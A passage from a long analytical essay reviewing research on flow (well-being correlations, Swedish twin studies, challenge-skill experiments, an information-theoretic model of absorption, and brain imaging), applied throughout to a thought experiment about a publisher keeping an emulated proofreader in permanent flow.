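| Positive feelings | 4 | 1,462 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.69 |
| General well-being | 7 | 2,048 | 0.38 | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 5 | 469 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.52 |
| Negative feelings | 4 | 1,187 | 0.03 | −0.23 to 0.28 |
| Burnout | 7 | 7,901 | −0.01 | −0.34 to 0.33 |

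Each of these figures draws on only a small part of the 60,110 people. Liu and colleagues give the correlation between flow and overall positive well-being as 0.44 in their results table and 0.52 in the text. Either way, people who have more flow at work tend to be more satisfied and feel better, but on average they don't report fewer bad feelings or less burnout. The intervals for bad feelings and burnout are so wide that flow could go with much less burnout in some workplaces and much more in others.

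Part of the link with satisfaction comes from the way researchers measure flow. The most popular questionnaire for flow at work treats enjoyment as one of its three parts and includes the statement "My work gives me a good feeling". Anyone who agrees with that will probably also say that she is satisfied with her job. Liu and colleagues checked whether studies with other questionnaires gave different results, and the correlations with attitudes to the job were about the same, so overlapping wording can't be the whole story. Still, Engeser and Baumann's ten statements do not mention enjoyment, and their correlation with happiness was only 0.31. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Engeser and Baumann followed the same people from moment to moment and did not correct for unreliability.)

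It is more useful to look at the parts of flow at work separately. Liu and colleagues found that satisfaction with life had a correlation of 0.22 with absorption, 0.35 with wanting to do the work for its own sake, and 0.44 with enjoyment. When they put all three into one model, wanting to do the work accounted for 66 per cent of the variation that the model explained, and absorption for only 12 per cent. Absorption, the part that a publisher most wants, is the least connected to life satisfaction. The people in the paradox of work lacked the desire to do the work, which seems to matter most.

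None of this establishes that flow makes people happy. Of the 113 studies, 76 measured everything at a single time, and only two were experiments. Happy people may find it easier to become absorbed, and a good manager may produce both flow and satisfaction. Researchers could test whether flow causes happiness by raising people's flow and seeing whether they become happier. Pursuit of Happiness describes a small 2011 trial in which Aherne, Moran and Lonsdale tried to raise flow. Six university athletes did mindfulness exercises from a CD for six weeks, and their flow scores in training rose sharply, while those of seven untrained athletes did not. Changing the athletes' attention was enough, without any change to their sport. But the researchers measured flow and mindfulness, not happiness, and the untrained group was given no other activity in place of the exercises.

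### What twins reveal about flow-prone people

Studying twins is another way to get closer to cause and effect. *Can flow proneness be protective against mental and cardiovascular health problems?* (Gaston, Ullén and colleagues, 2024) combined a survey of 9,361 Swedish twins with national hospital and outpatient records. The survey measured flow proneness at work, at leisure and in household tasks. For each additional point on the scale, the likelihood of a diagnosis over time was 16 per cent lower for depression, 16 per cent lower for anxiety and about 5 per cent lower for cardiovascular disease.

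One point is a small difference on this scale, since scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. In the same model, someone one standard deviation above average would have a rate of depression about 43 per cent lower than someone with an average score (0.84 raised to the power 3.2 is 0.57).

Much of this has to do with personality. Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and to feel anxious, irritable or low, had a correlation of −0.42 with flow proneness, and neurotic people are also more likely to become ill. When Gaston and colleagues compared people with equal neuroticism, each extra point of flow proneness went with a rate only 6 per cent lower for depression and 5 per cent lower for anxiety, and the links with the other illnesses were no longer statistically significant. In this comparison, one standard deviation of flow proneness went with a rate of depression about 18 per cent lower,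 less than half the original difference.

Illness could also reduce flow, since a depressed person finds it hard to concentrate on anything. Many of the diagnoses in the main analysis came before the survey. A second analysis included only people first diagnosed after the survey, and the results for depression and anxiety barely changed. Diagnosed illness is therefore unlikely to explain the link, though some people may already have been mildly depressed when they took the survey.

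Genes and upbringing could also produce both flow proneness and good health. Identical twins share their genes and grew up in the same home, so Gaston and colleagues compared twins within pairs. Each additional point of flow proneness was associated with a 16 per cent lower risk of depression, or 13 per cent after allowing for neuroticism. This result is consistent with flow protecting people from depression. But only 97 pairs differed in the way the depression analysis required, and the plausible range for the 13 per cent figure runs from 1 to 24 per cent, which includes the 6 per cent found in the full sample. For anxiety, the link within pairs was no longer significant after allowing for neuroticism.

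In an earlier Swedish study, Miriam Mosing and her colleagues likewise found that genes and family background explained part, but not all, of the link between flow proneness and symptoms of burnout and depression. In a separate study, *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Relationship between Flow Proneness* (2012), Mosing, Pedersen and colleagues estimated that genetic differences accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in flow proneness among Swedes aged 51 to 66. Flow-prone people were slightly less fearful of new situations and slightly more likely to believe that they control what happens to them. The correlations were just under 0.2, and shared genes explained nearly all of them.

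These findings have different consequences for different ways of making flow permanent. If a publisher copies its most flow-prone proofreader, the copies have all her traits. If her genes make her calm, and the calm protects her from depression, every copy is calm and protected too, whether or not flow itself helps. If a publisher instead puts an anxious proofreader into flow, by arranging her tasks or editing her brain, she gets only the benefit that flow itself causes. On the Swedish evidence, flow may well protect against depression, but probably a good deal less than the raw figures suggest.

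### Why the gain does not simply multiply

Even if a little flow makes a person's day slightly better, it doesn't follow that spending the whole day in flow would make it far better.

Engeser and Baumann's averages can be used to estimate how much happiness permanent flow would add. Given the correlation of 0.31 and the spread of the two ratings, each extra point of flow goes with about a third of a point of happiness (0.31 × 1.22 ÷ 1.16 = 0.33). Their employees averaged 4.97 for flow and 5.07 for happiness. Raising flow by 2.03 points, to the maximum of 7, would therefore add about 0.66 points of happiness, for a total of 5.73. The same employees averaged 5.68 while gardening, painting or making music. Even if the relationship were linear up to the maximum and entirely causal, permanent flow at full strength would feel only about as good as those activities, which is pleasant but far short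 of the paradise that Bostrom mentions as a possibility.

The straight line may not hold, because the benefit of flow could depend on the hours without it. Suppose a proofreader is awake for sixteen hours and in flow for two of them, and her average happiness over the day is 0.25 points higher than on a day without flow. Flow for all sixteen hours is eight times as much, so simple multiplication predicts a gain of 2 points. Whether that is right depends on when she felt the benefit:

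- If she felt 2 points happier during the two hours of flow and no different afterwards, filling the day with flow does add 2 points.
- If she felt 1 point happier during flow and 1 point happier for the two hours after it, filling the day adds only 1 point, because no hours remain for the afterglow.
- If she felt no different during flow and 2 points happier for the two hours after it, filling the day adds nothing.

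All three cases produce the same 0.25 points on the day with two hours of flow, so surveys that compare people's overall happiness on such days can't distinguish them. Let *f* be the share of the day spent in flow, *d* the gain during flow, and *g* the gain during an equally long period afterwards. When flow takes up no more than half the day, the average gain is *f*(*d* + *g*). Beyond that it is *fd* + (1 − *f*)*g*, and when flow fills the whole day it is *d*. If *g* is larger than *d*, the average gain is highest when flow fills half the day.

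The gain during flow might also shrink as flow fills more of the day. Engeser and Baumann cite work by Corinna Peifer suggesting that flow shares some features with stress, and they argue that people need to alternate challenging activity with rest to avoid harm. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that flow's effect on fatigue depends on how long it lasts. Restarting a rested copy would avoid the fatigue. It would also preserve the contrast with ordinary days, since each run would begin with memories of them, but it would prevent the copy from experiencing any benefits that come after flow.

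Existing studies can't show whether permanent flow would raise well-being, because even the people in them with the most flow are far from being in it all the time. On the Swedish questionnaire, the highest frequency respondents can choose is "Every day, or almost every day". Someone could choose that for every question about flow and still be in flow for only half an hour a day.

A pattern found between people may not hold within one person's life. In a 2009 study that Pursuit of Happiness also summarises, Collins, Sarkisian and Winner had 54 people aged 70 to 89 record their flow and happiness every evening for a week. People were no happier on days with flow than on days without it, although they were happier when the flow was of higher quality. But the people with the most flow days were less happy on average than the others. Perhaps unhappy people seek out flow to cheer themselves up.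 If so, more flow could be good for each of them, but a publisher that selected emulations for how often they entered flow might select unhappy ones.

Almost everything psychologists know about flow and happiness is based on people whose flow comes and goes. Reuteler-Maggio and colleagues report that, in studies that follow people over time, an average of 71.5 per cent of the variation in flow is within the same person, compared with about 45 per cent for positive mood. An engineer could avoid the arithmetic above by holding the feeling of reward steady in the proofreader's brain, because the engineer would then choose the gain during flow. But studies of secretaries, welders and twins would offer little guidance about what the proofreader experienced.

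## What laboratory experiments show about the causes of flow

In the survey and pager studies, nobody controlled how difficult people's activities were. If a proofreader reports more flow on a hard book, the book may have absorbed her, or she may have picked it because she was already alert. In a laboratory, a psychologist can give people a task, change one thing about it and ask how absorbed they were. These experiments could help someone work out how to adjust an emulation's tasks to keep it in flow.

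### Too easy, matched and too hard

In the standard experiment, people do the same task when it is far too easy, when it matches their skill and when it is far too hard. Researchers treat the matched level as the flow condition. *A video-game-based method to induce states of high and low flow* (Joessel, Pichon and Bavelier, 2023) reviews many such studies. In one, Tetris pieces fell very slowly, at a speed that adjusted to the player's performance, or so fast that it was hard to clear a single line. In another, ranked chess players faced a computer rated 400 points below them (about a 90 per cent chance of winning), at their own rating, or 400 points above them (about a 10 per cent chance). Three of the studies, including the chess one, set the levels for each player in advance, and all three found the most flow at the matched level.

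In this design, bored or frustrated people may stop trying. The experiment then compares someone who is playing with someone who has given up, and any difference may have little to do with flow. In some of the studies, only the matched level adapted to the player, so the adaptation itself could also have caused the difference.

Joessel and colleagues tried to fix this with a shooting game, Unreal Tournament 2004. They found the difficulty level at which each player killed opponents about as often as they died, then compared it with a level three steps harder, which was frustrating but not hopeless. Across three experiments with more than 90 people, players tried their best at both levels, but their flow scores were much higher at the level matched to their skill, by an average of 1.31 standard deviations.

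So people lose flow when a task is much too hard for them, even if they keep trying. Part of the measured effect comes from the questionnaire, which has sections on challenge–skill balance and sense of control. An overwhelming opponent lowers both almost by definition. The experiments also had no condition in which the task was too easy. This case matters more for permanent flow, because someone who does the same job for years is more likely to become too good for it than to find it too hard.

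### When balance matters less

In 2015, Fong and colleagues pooled 28 studies of challenge–skill balance and found a moderate link between balance and flow, and a smaller one between balance and wanting to do an activity for its own sake. The link with flow was weaker in studies of work or education, and in studies that used experience sampling. *A Scoping Review of Flow Research* treats this result as confirming that balance is a condition of flow, along with clear goals and a sense of control. But a moderate average could also mean that balance matters a lot in some activities and very little in others.

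Engeser and Rheinberg (2008), in *Flow, performance and moderators of challenge-skill balance*, suspected that the effect of this balance on flow depends on what is at stake. They studied three activities of differing importance and measured flow with the ten statements that Engeser and Baumann later used. Participants also rated whether the demands on them were too low, just right or too high.

The least important activity was Pac-Man, which 60 people played knowing that their scores had no consequences. The results fit the classic theory well. On a seven-point scale, flow averaged 4.68 and 5.21 in two rounds of medium difficulty, 3.83 in a very easy round and 3.08 in a very hard one.

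For the most important activity, statistics, 246 psychology students worked on a practice problem a week before an exam they had to pass. After ten minutes an alarm went off and they filled in the flow questionnaire. Students who found the demands just right averaged 5.1 for flow, and those who found them slightly too low averaged 5.0. Flow fell only when the demands were too high, down to 2.4 for the six students who felt completely overwhelmed. Students who felt more skilled had much more flow, but it made no difference whether their skill matched the difficulty. Results for a voluntary French course, which mattered more than Pac-Man and less than the exam, fell between the results for those two activities early in the semester and showed no clear pattern later.

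The same pattern appeared within the statistics group, where flow peaked at a "just right" level of difficulty only among students who felt little was at stake, not among those worried about failing. Engeser and Rheinberg explain that when failure would have serious consequences, a task at the limit of one's ability is threatening, and people become absorbed only if they have some skill to spare.

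This evidence has gaps. The researchers varied the difficulty only in Pac-Man, and learning statistics differs from Pac-Man in many ways besides importance. Only 41 of the statistics students rated the demands as lower than just right, most of them only slightly lower, and none of them had mastered the subject. Still, the evidence suggests that the proofreader may stay in flow on pages she finds rather easy, since her work is important in this sense, especially if she stops running when she does it badly. The publisher would then not have to match each chapter closely to her skill, and a chapter she had an even chance of getting wrong might be a bad choice.

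The balance between difficulty and skill may matter less than expected, even in games. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, had 311 people play a short board game against a computer opponent that could steer the final score. It aimed to lose by 15 points to one group, draw with another, and beat the third by 15. It did this very accurately. Everyone in the first group won, the typical player in the second finished one point behind, and 94 per cent of the third lost. Players reported about the same sense of control in all three groups, so they do not seem to have noticed that the computer was steering the score.

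They also enjoyed the game about equally. Average enjoyment was 39.3 in the easy group, 38.2 in the balanced group and 37.5 in the hard group. After the paid part, 20, 29 and 30 per cent of these groups, respectively, chose to play again. Both sets of differences were small enough to be chance. The experiment measured enjoyment rather than flow, and people played for only about seven minutes, so the novelty of the game may have kept them interested. Still, the classic theory implies that an even contest is important, so it is surprising that people who were certain to win or almost certain to lose had about as much fun as those in close games.

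Cutting and colleagues think earlier research made balance look more important than it is. All 28 studies in the meta-analysis asked people to rate the difficulty, their own skill or the balance between the two, and some took the balance score from the same questionnaire as the flow score. People who enjoyed a game will tend to say its difficulty was about right. The few studies that measured balance objectively had conflicting results. Online chess players most enjoyed close games, users of an online maths game played longer the easier it was, and children learning to read were equally engaged whether they succeeded 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

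These experiments suggest that people lose flow when a task is far too hard for them, and lose less, or sometimes none, when it is too easy. A publisher that relied only on matching difficulty to skill would have a fairly weak means of producing flow.

### Difficulty and effort

People usually try hardest at tasks that are difficult but possible, which are also the tasks supposed to produce flow. So perhaps effort produces flow, and the match between challenge and skill matters only because it gets people to try. Lu, Van der Linden and Bakker (2025) tried to separate the effects of difficulty and effort in *Disentangling the effects of task difficulty and effort on flow experience*.

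The researchers showed 37 students pairs of images made of black and grey squares and asked whether the two images were the same. The grids were 2 by 2, 8 by 8 or 14 by 14, which the students found too easy, about right and too hard respectively. To change effort without changing difficulty, the researchers varied how often the students expected the images to differ, since someone who expects a difference should search for longer before giving up. They told the students before some blocks of trials that half the pairs would differ, which was true of every block, and before others that 80 per cent would.

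The students did search slightly longer on the two larger grids, but the effect was so small that it appeared only when the researchers analysed all 8,785 trials individually, not when they averaged each student's times. Flow hardly changed. With truthful expectations, it was highest at the middle difficulty, but this pattern just missed statistical significance and accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. With inflated expectations, the peak was no longer detectable because flow fell slightly less on the hardest grid, though that difference could also have been due to chance.

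Lu and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence that effort plays a part in flow. The evidence is very weak, because the false expectation barely changed how hard people tried and 37 students are too few to detect small effects. The hypothesis can be consistent with the definition of flow, on which a task feels less effortful than usual, because someone can put in a lot of effort without feeling it as a strain. But an owner could not count on producing flow simply by making an emulation try harder.

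### Flow as information

Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022) offer a precise alternative to balance in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*. They propose that people become absorbed in an activity when the result of each attempt settles a lot of uncertainty about whether they will get what they want.

Their theory has two variables. The means, *M*, is a state that someone brings about in pursuit of a goal, such as hitting or missing a bullseye. The end, *E*, is the outcome, such as winning a prize or getting nothing. Flow increases with the mutual information between them, which is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula is:

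*I*(*M*;*E*) = Σ *p*(*m*,*e*) × log₂ [ *p*(*m*,*e*) ÷ ( *p*(*m*) × *p*(*e*) ) ]

The sum runs over every combination of a result *m* and an outcome *e*. The term *p*(*m*,*e*) is the probability of that combination, and *p*(*m*) and *p*(*e*) are the separate probabilities of the result and the outcome. Mutual information is the person's uncertainty about the outcome before the attempt, minus the uncertainty that remains after they have seen how the attempt went. All the probabilities are the person's own estimates, conscious or not, and they can be wrong.

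Suppose the publisher plants one error on each page and gives the proofreader a bonus when, and only when, she finds it. If she finds half of the errors, there are two possible outcomes for a page, each with a probability of 0.5. Either she finds the error and gets the bonus, or she misses it and gets no bonus. Each outcome contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 0.5 bits, so the total is 1 bit.

If the bonus is less reliable, so that she gets it after 90 per cent of finds and 10 per cent of misses, the four combinations have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. The two likely ones contribute 0.763 bits in total and the two unlikely ones −0.232, which leaves 0.53 bits. The total is lower because she is still unsure about the bonus after seeing how she did.

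Finally, suppose the bonus is reliable again but she finds 99 per cent of the errors. The finds contribute 0.99 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.99), or 0.014, and the misses 0.01 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.01), or 0.066. The total is about 0.08 bits. She was already almost certain of the bonus, so finding the error removes almost no uncertainty.

| Chance of success | Chance of the reward after success | Chance of the reward after failure | Mutual information |
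|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 bit |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 20% or 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 100% | 0% | 0.08 bits |

Melnikoff and colleagues speculate that this kind of absorption helps people learn. Most actions have nothing to do with most goals, so someone who got absorbed when results and outcomes were closely linked, and bored when they weren't, would spend their time on connections worth learning.

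### Testing the theory with a rigged game

The experimenters tested the theory with a simple computer game they invented. A grey tile appears, and the player has to press the space bar before it disappears. Pressing in time, a hit, changes the tile's colour and affects the chance of a jackpot, worth ten cents in the first experiments. The experimenters told players the true odds of a jackpot after a hit and after a miss, but secretly fixed how often players would hit. Some tiles disappeared after 250 milliseconds, which is too fast for almost anyone, and others after 750, which is easy. To the players, it felt as if they were slightly too slow on some tiles and just in time on others.

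This let the experimenters change the information without changing the pay. When players hit half the time, they earn an average of five cents a round whether a hit makes the jackpot certain or only slightly more likely than a miss does. But the information is 1 bit in the first case and 0.03 bits in the second.

In the first two experiments, 365 and 249 people each played two versions of the game for 50 rounds and rated how immersive, engaging, engrossing and addictive each version was. Flow rose with mutual information across the whole range. Across all combinations of hit rate and jackpot odds, the pattern of flow correlated at 0.88 with the pattern the formula predicts. Challenge–skill balance could not explain this, because it was uncorrelated with mutual information in the first experiment and negatively correlated with it in the second. In the second experiment, people also pressed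 faster and more consistently when mutual information was higher, which suggests that they were paying closer attention.

The results for enjoyment were less clear. In the second experiment, people's enjoyment ratings rose only slightly with information, and the rise was not statistically significant. But when people had to choose one of the two games to play again, they tended to choose the one with more information. Melnikoff and colleagues acknowledge that their results for enjoyment depended more on how they processed the data than their results for flow and attention did.

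The games with more information also differed in other ways. For example, a hit was worth more and players felt more in control. The third experiment, with about 240 people, was meant to rule out these differences as explanations. The hit rate was always 50 per cent and a hit always won ten cents, so only the result of a miss varied. In the neutral game a miss won nothing, in the punish game it cost two cents, and in the mixture game it did one or the other at random. A fifth experiment, with 397 people, compared two hand games, Rock, Paper, Scissors and Odds vs. Evens, played against a computer that chose at random.

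| Game | Possible results of a round | Average pay per round | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +10 or 0 cents | 5 cents | 1 bit |
| Punish | +10 or −2 cents | 4 cents | 1 bit |
| Mixture | +10, 0 or −2 cents | 4.5 cents | 1.5 bits |
| Odds vs. Evens | +3 or −1 cents | 1 cent | 1 bit |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | +3, 0 or −1 cents | 0.67 cents | 1.58 bits |

The theory predicted both results. Flow in the mixture game was about 0.3 points higher on a nine-point scale than in either of the others, which did not differ from each other. Without the theory, it is hard to explain why people were most absorbed by the game with a middling amount of punishment. They enjoyed the mixture game 0.34 points more than the punish game, but not detectably more than the neutral one. Rock, Paper, Scissors scored 0.59 points higher than Odds vs. Evens on both flow and enjoyment, although it paid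 less.

In the fourth experiment, 941 people either played the tile game or watched it. Information raised flow for the players but not for the watchers, so an uncertain outcome was not enough unless people were trying to bring it about. Yet the players had very little influence on the outcome. They had to press the key, but no amount of skill could have raised their hit rate much, and in the hand games skill made no difference.

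### How far the results reach

The theory is more exact than anything else in flow research, and four of its five experiments tested predictions registered in advance. But in the third and fifth experiments, the game with more information also had three possible results instead of two, so people may have just liked the variety. The other three experiments kept to two results, but in those, information rose together with the value of a hit and the feeling of control. The theory explains all five sets of results, while a rival would need at least two separate explanations. However, one team ran all the experiments, using short online games.

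The questions also covered only part of flow. "Immersive", "engaging" and "engrossing" describe absorption, not a feeling of effortless control, and the researchers measured enjoyment separately, with weaker results. The theory may therefore explain only absorption, one of the three features in Norsworthy and colleagues' definition of flow. An owner who used it to design work might produce the anxious fixation that Bostrom described just as easily as flow.

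The board game experiment by Cutting and colleagues is an accidental test of the theory. If the end is winning, drawing or losing, and players know their chances, the mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty of the result. That uncertainty was zero in the easy group, where everyone won, about 0.3 bits in the hard group and about 1.3 bits in the balanced group. Enjoyment did not track these large differences. The comparison is rough, because two games are too few for players to learn that they will always win, and players may have cared more about each move than about the final result. Melnikoff and colleagues admit that this difficulty is general, since what counts as the means and the end depends on how the person sees the task. The theory is therefore much easier to apply to a tile game than to reading a book.

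### What happens when the worker masters the task

Melnikoff and colleagues don't discuss what happens as people get better at a task, but their formula implies that mastering a fixed task eventually reduces flow, which matters for any attempt to make flow permanent. If the proofreader gets a bonus for every planted error she finds, the information is 0.72 bits when she finds 20 per cent of them and 1 bit when she finds 50 per cent, so at first her flow should grow with her skill. The information then falls to 0.72 bits at 80 per cent, 0.47 at 90, 0.08 at 99 and zero if she becomes perfect. The review *Boredom and curiosity* similarly treats a scarcity of information as a key concept in boredom.

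The loss might be fairly small. Half a bit of extra information in the mixture game added about 0.3 points of flow, and an extra 0.58 bits in Rock, Paper, Scissors added 0.59 points. If flow changed at similar rates below 1 bit, going from 50 to 99 per cent success would lower the proofreader's flow by 0.6 to 0.9 points on a nine-point scale. The statistics students kept their flow when the work was a little too easy for them, which also suggests that mastery might not eliminate flow. But nobody in these experiments did a task they had mastered months before.

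People can also make a mastered task challenging again by setting new goals, which the formula allows for. Someone who finds every error can start to care about finding them quickly, or about explaining each one elegantly to the author. If she sees eight equally likely grades of success instead of two, and each grade matters to her, the information rises from 1 bit to 3. Joe Kramer, the welder who enjoyed his job and could do every task in his plant, may have done something like this. The worker must be able to set her own goals, which an owner who wants only the errors found may not allow.

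If she can't, and the publisher can't directly hold her brain in a state of flow, it has three ways to keep her absorbed. It can keep making the task harder, stop her from learning, or make her feel uncertain when she has no reason to be.

Making the task harder keeps the challenge real and lets her keep improving. The computer opponent in Cutting and colleagues' study shows that software can adjust difficulty to each person without their noticing, at least in a board game. Proofreading is harder to adjust, because books don't keep getting more difficult. Under the formula, she should also fail half the time, but the publisher wants her to miss as few errors as possible. The publisher could add a second goal, such as a time limit for each page that she meets about half the time, though hurrying might make her miss more errors.

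Stopping her from learning also leaves her with a real challenge. If her skill is frozen at the point where she finds half of the errors, she can still succeed or fail on each page, depending on how well she reads. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) distinguish four things that psychologists have called competence: having an effect, using a skill, performing well, and seeing one's abilities grow. She would keep the first two and some of the third, but she would no longer see her abilities grow.

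Whether that would end her flow depends on which theory is right. On the informational theory, it shouldn't. Rock, Paper, Scissors against a random opponent, for example, provides 1.58 bits every round, for ever, although there is nothing to learn. But Lintunen and colleagues also describe models, developed for artificial agents, in which reward comes from learning progress, the rate at which performance changes. In these models, an endless random game would soon stop being rewarding, as would work at which one never improves. Cutting and colleagues mention, as one of several possible explanations, that people enjoy well-matched challenges because they feel themselves improving. In their experiment, the opponent adapted so well that players made almost no measurable progress, which Cutting and colleagues think may have hidden the effect they were looking for. The tile and hand games stopped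 after 50 rounds, but an experiment in which people played a random game for thousands of rounds could distinguish the two theories.

If learning progress is what absorbs people, the way the publisher stops her learning also matters. An edit that blocked learning altogether would leave her with no progress. State restart would let her improve for forty minutes and then return her to the beginning, so she would make the same rapid early progress in every run. The work would also feel fresh to her each time. In another model that Lintunen and colleagues describe, the reward for reaching a situation is divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has been there, so the hundredth visit is worth a tenth of the first. A restart would return the count to its value when the publisher saved her state.

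The third way is to give her false uncertainty. The probabilities in the formula are her own estimates, so the publisher could let her find 99 per cent of the errors while she felt each time that she had an even chance of missing. The simplest method is to edit her expectations, but if she could still learn about herself, a few hundred successes would correct them, so the publisher would have to prevent that kind of learning too. She would then be an expert who could never learn to trust her own ability. This might not produce flow, because flow includes a sense of control. The statistics students who had a lot at stake were absorbed when they felt they had more skill than they needed and much less absorbed when they felt they had too little.

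The publisher could also rig the feedback, as the experimenters did in the tile game, and tell her that she had missed errors she had in fact found. Her doubts would then be reasonable, given what she knew, and the experiments suggest that she would be absorbed, at least for a while. But the challenge would be false, because the publisher would already have decided whether to give her the bonus, and reading more carefully would not change that.

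## What brain studies say about holding a mind in flow

The publisher's most drastic option is to hold the proofreader's simulated brain in flow directly, without changing her tasks. If flow is absorption, effortless control and intrinsic reward, the publisher's engineer would first have to find out what brain activity produces each of them, and whether that activity stays roughly level during flow or keeps changing with the task. The engineer could hold steady activity at its level, but activity that responds to the page would stop responding if it were held constant.

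### A chemical signal for staying or leaving

The most detailed proposal concerns the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases most of the brain's norepinephrine. This chemical affects how alert people are and how strongly their brains respond to events. In 2005, Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen argued that the cells also help determine whether someone continues a task or looks for something better to do. *The Neuroscience of the Flow State* (Van der Linden, Tops and Bakker, 2021) applies their theory to flow.

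The cells keep up a baseline level of norepinephrine and add short bursts in response to events. Different combinations of the two go with different ways of relating to a task:

| Mode | Baseline | Bursts | How the person feels | Laboratory condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Weak | Bored or tired | Task too easy |
| Exploitation | Intermediate | Strong, mainly for events that matter to the task | Absorbed | Task matched to skill |
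| Exploration | High | Much the same for many kinds of event | Frustrated or distracted | Task too hard |

People move between these modes as the rewards of the task change relative to its costs. While the proofreader is finding errors with reasonable effort, her baseline stays in the middle, and a misspelt name sets off a burst but a noise in the corridor doesn't. If the text is so garbled that she makes no progress however hard she works, her baseline rises, the noise sets off a burst as readily as the name, and her attention drifts to other things she could be doing. Flow would be how the exploitation mode feels at its strongest.

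Mark Gilzenrat and his colleagues observed people making such a shift. They measured pupil size, which partly tracks activity in the locus coeruleus. People earned money for correct answers, and the questions gradually became harder and worth more. At any time, people could press a button to return to easy questions worth less. At first, both their baseline pupil size and the widening after each question increased. Once the questions became so hard that success was unlikely, the baseline was high and the widening after each question was small. This pattern predicted when people would press the button.

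Some causal evidence also comes from rhesus monkeys. When experimenters gave them clonidine, a drug that reduces norepinephrine, the monkeys became less willing to work for rewards, although the drug didn't seem to change how they processed the rewards themselves. This connects norepinephrine to effort, which isn't the same as flow, and van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested the link with flow directly. One result they cite only partly fits the theory. People using Facebook had wider pupils when overloaded than when in flow, as the theory predicts, but their pupils were also wider when they were relaxing, which it doesn't predict. Perhaps the relaxed people were taking in their surroundings, as in the exploration mode, but such explanations are easy to think of afterwards.

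### Pupils and brain waves

Lu, van der Linden and Bakker then tested the link in *Changes in pupil dilation and P300 amplitude* (2023). In the task, students guarded the door of a spaceship, letting in residents and keeping out viruses as alien figures appeared one at a time. At the easiest level, they only had to watch for one particular figure. At the harder levels, a figure was a virus if it matched the figure one, two or three places earlier, depending on the level. Each level had 80 figures and took five to seven minutes. After each level, the students rated how far they had been "in the zone" and how the demands compared with their skill.

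The researchers measured the width of the pupils before each figure and how much they widened after it. They also measured the P300, a brain wave that occurs about 300 milliseconds after an event and may partly reflect bursts from the locus coeruleus. They had usable brain recordings from 36 students and usable pupil recordings from 32.

Flow, pupil widening and the P300 were all highest when the task seemed neither too easy nor too hard. Baseline pupil size rose steadily with difficulty, again as the theory predicts. When a student reported more flow, that student's pupils widened more, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty. The P300 showed no such link with flow.

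So the bursts may well be related to flow. But flow accounted for only about 6.5 per cent of the variation in how much the pupils widened, so an engineer who monitored the proofreader's pupils would learn little about whether she was in flow. The students also reported a lot of flow at the easiest level, where they got 96.8 per cent of the answers right. Lu and colleagues think doing so well may have been satisfying in itself.

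Brain signals can also fail to distinguish flow from strain. In *Shielding the Mind With Flow*, Lingelbach, Vorreuther and colleagues (2025) had 13 people collect diamonds in a computer game while avoiding enemies. A new enemy appeared every 45 seconds in the easy version and every second in the overload version, up to 180. For the flow version, players chose a pace they enjoyed, and the software kept adjusting it. Throughout, players silently counted occasional tones, because the brain's response to a tone should be weaker the more attention the game takes up.

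The researchers expected flow to produce the weakest responses. Instead, flow and overload both differed from the easy version but showed similar levels of engagement in the brain, even though players found the flow version more pleasant and played it better. A computer program that learned each player's full pattern of responses could tell all three versions apart more often than chance, but the differences it detected could have come from the 180 enemies on the screen as easily as from flow. An engineer who held the proofreader's attention at the level seen in flow might also be matching the level seen in overload.

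### Reward, and two kinds of wanting it to continue

Activity in the brain's reward system might distinguish flow from strain if attention doesn't. Martin Ulrich and his colleagues scanned 27 men doing sums that were too easy, matched to their ability or too hard. During the matched sums, more blood flowed to the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps process rewards. Richard Huskey and his colleagues scanned 18 people playing a video game at three levels of difficulty. At the matched level, the putamen was again more active, as was the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people keep to a goal.

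It is unclear whether the two regions also work together more closely in flow. *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* (Blank, Klucharev and Shestakova, 2026) reports that their activity was more closely connected at the matched level, and concludes that flow couples reward with control. But *The brain in flow*, a systematic review of 25 studies by Alameda, Sanabria and Ciria, describes a second analysis of Huskey's recordings that compared whole networks and found no more connection between control and reward at the matched level than at the others. With only 18 players, neither analysis can settle the question. If the coupling is real, the engineer's job is harder, because holding each region at the right level wouldn't make the two change together.

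The engineer would also have to choose which part of reward to hold. *Go with the flow*, an earlier review by van der Linden, Tops and Bakker (2020), distinguishes liking, the enjoyment of a reward, from wanting, the drive to get it. Both involve the nucleus accumbens, a small structure that receives dopamine, but liking depends more on its outer shell and wanting on its core. After flow ends, people usually report that it was pleasant. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that people may mostly feel wanting during flow and liking afterwards. They allow that the mood in flow could even be anger, if it energises the person.

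If ordinary flow involves wanting without liking, then holding an emulated proofreader in that state would keep her eager for the next line without letting her enjoy any line she reads. An engineer could add liking, which would make her life better but less like ordinary flow.

The evidence on dopamine itself comes mainly from differences between people. Örjan de Manzano and his colleagues found that flow-prone people have more dopamine D2 receptors available in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens and putamen. People with more of these receptors available also tend to be less impulsive and better at controlling their emotions, and either trait could help them stay absorbed. The finding might help a publisher choose whom to copy, but it doesn't show that adding receptors to an existing mind would put it in flow.

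### Whether the self goes quiet

People in flow stop thinking about themselves, and several studies have looked for this in the default mode network, a set of brain regions most active when people daydream, reflect on themselves or have little to do. In Ulrich's experiment, the medial prefrontal cortex, a core part of this network, was less active during the matched sums than during either the easy or the hard ones. In Huskey's experiment, the network became active when the game was too easy. But Alameda and colleagues' review also includes a study of 31 video-game players that found more activity in the network during flow.

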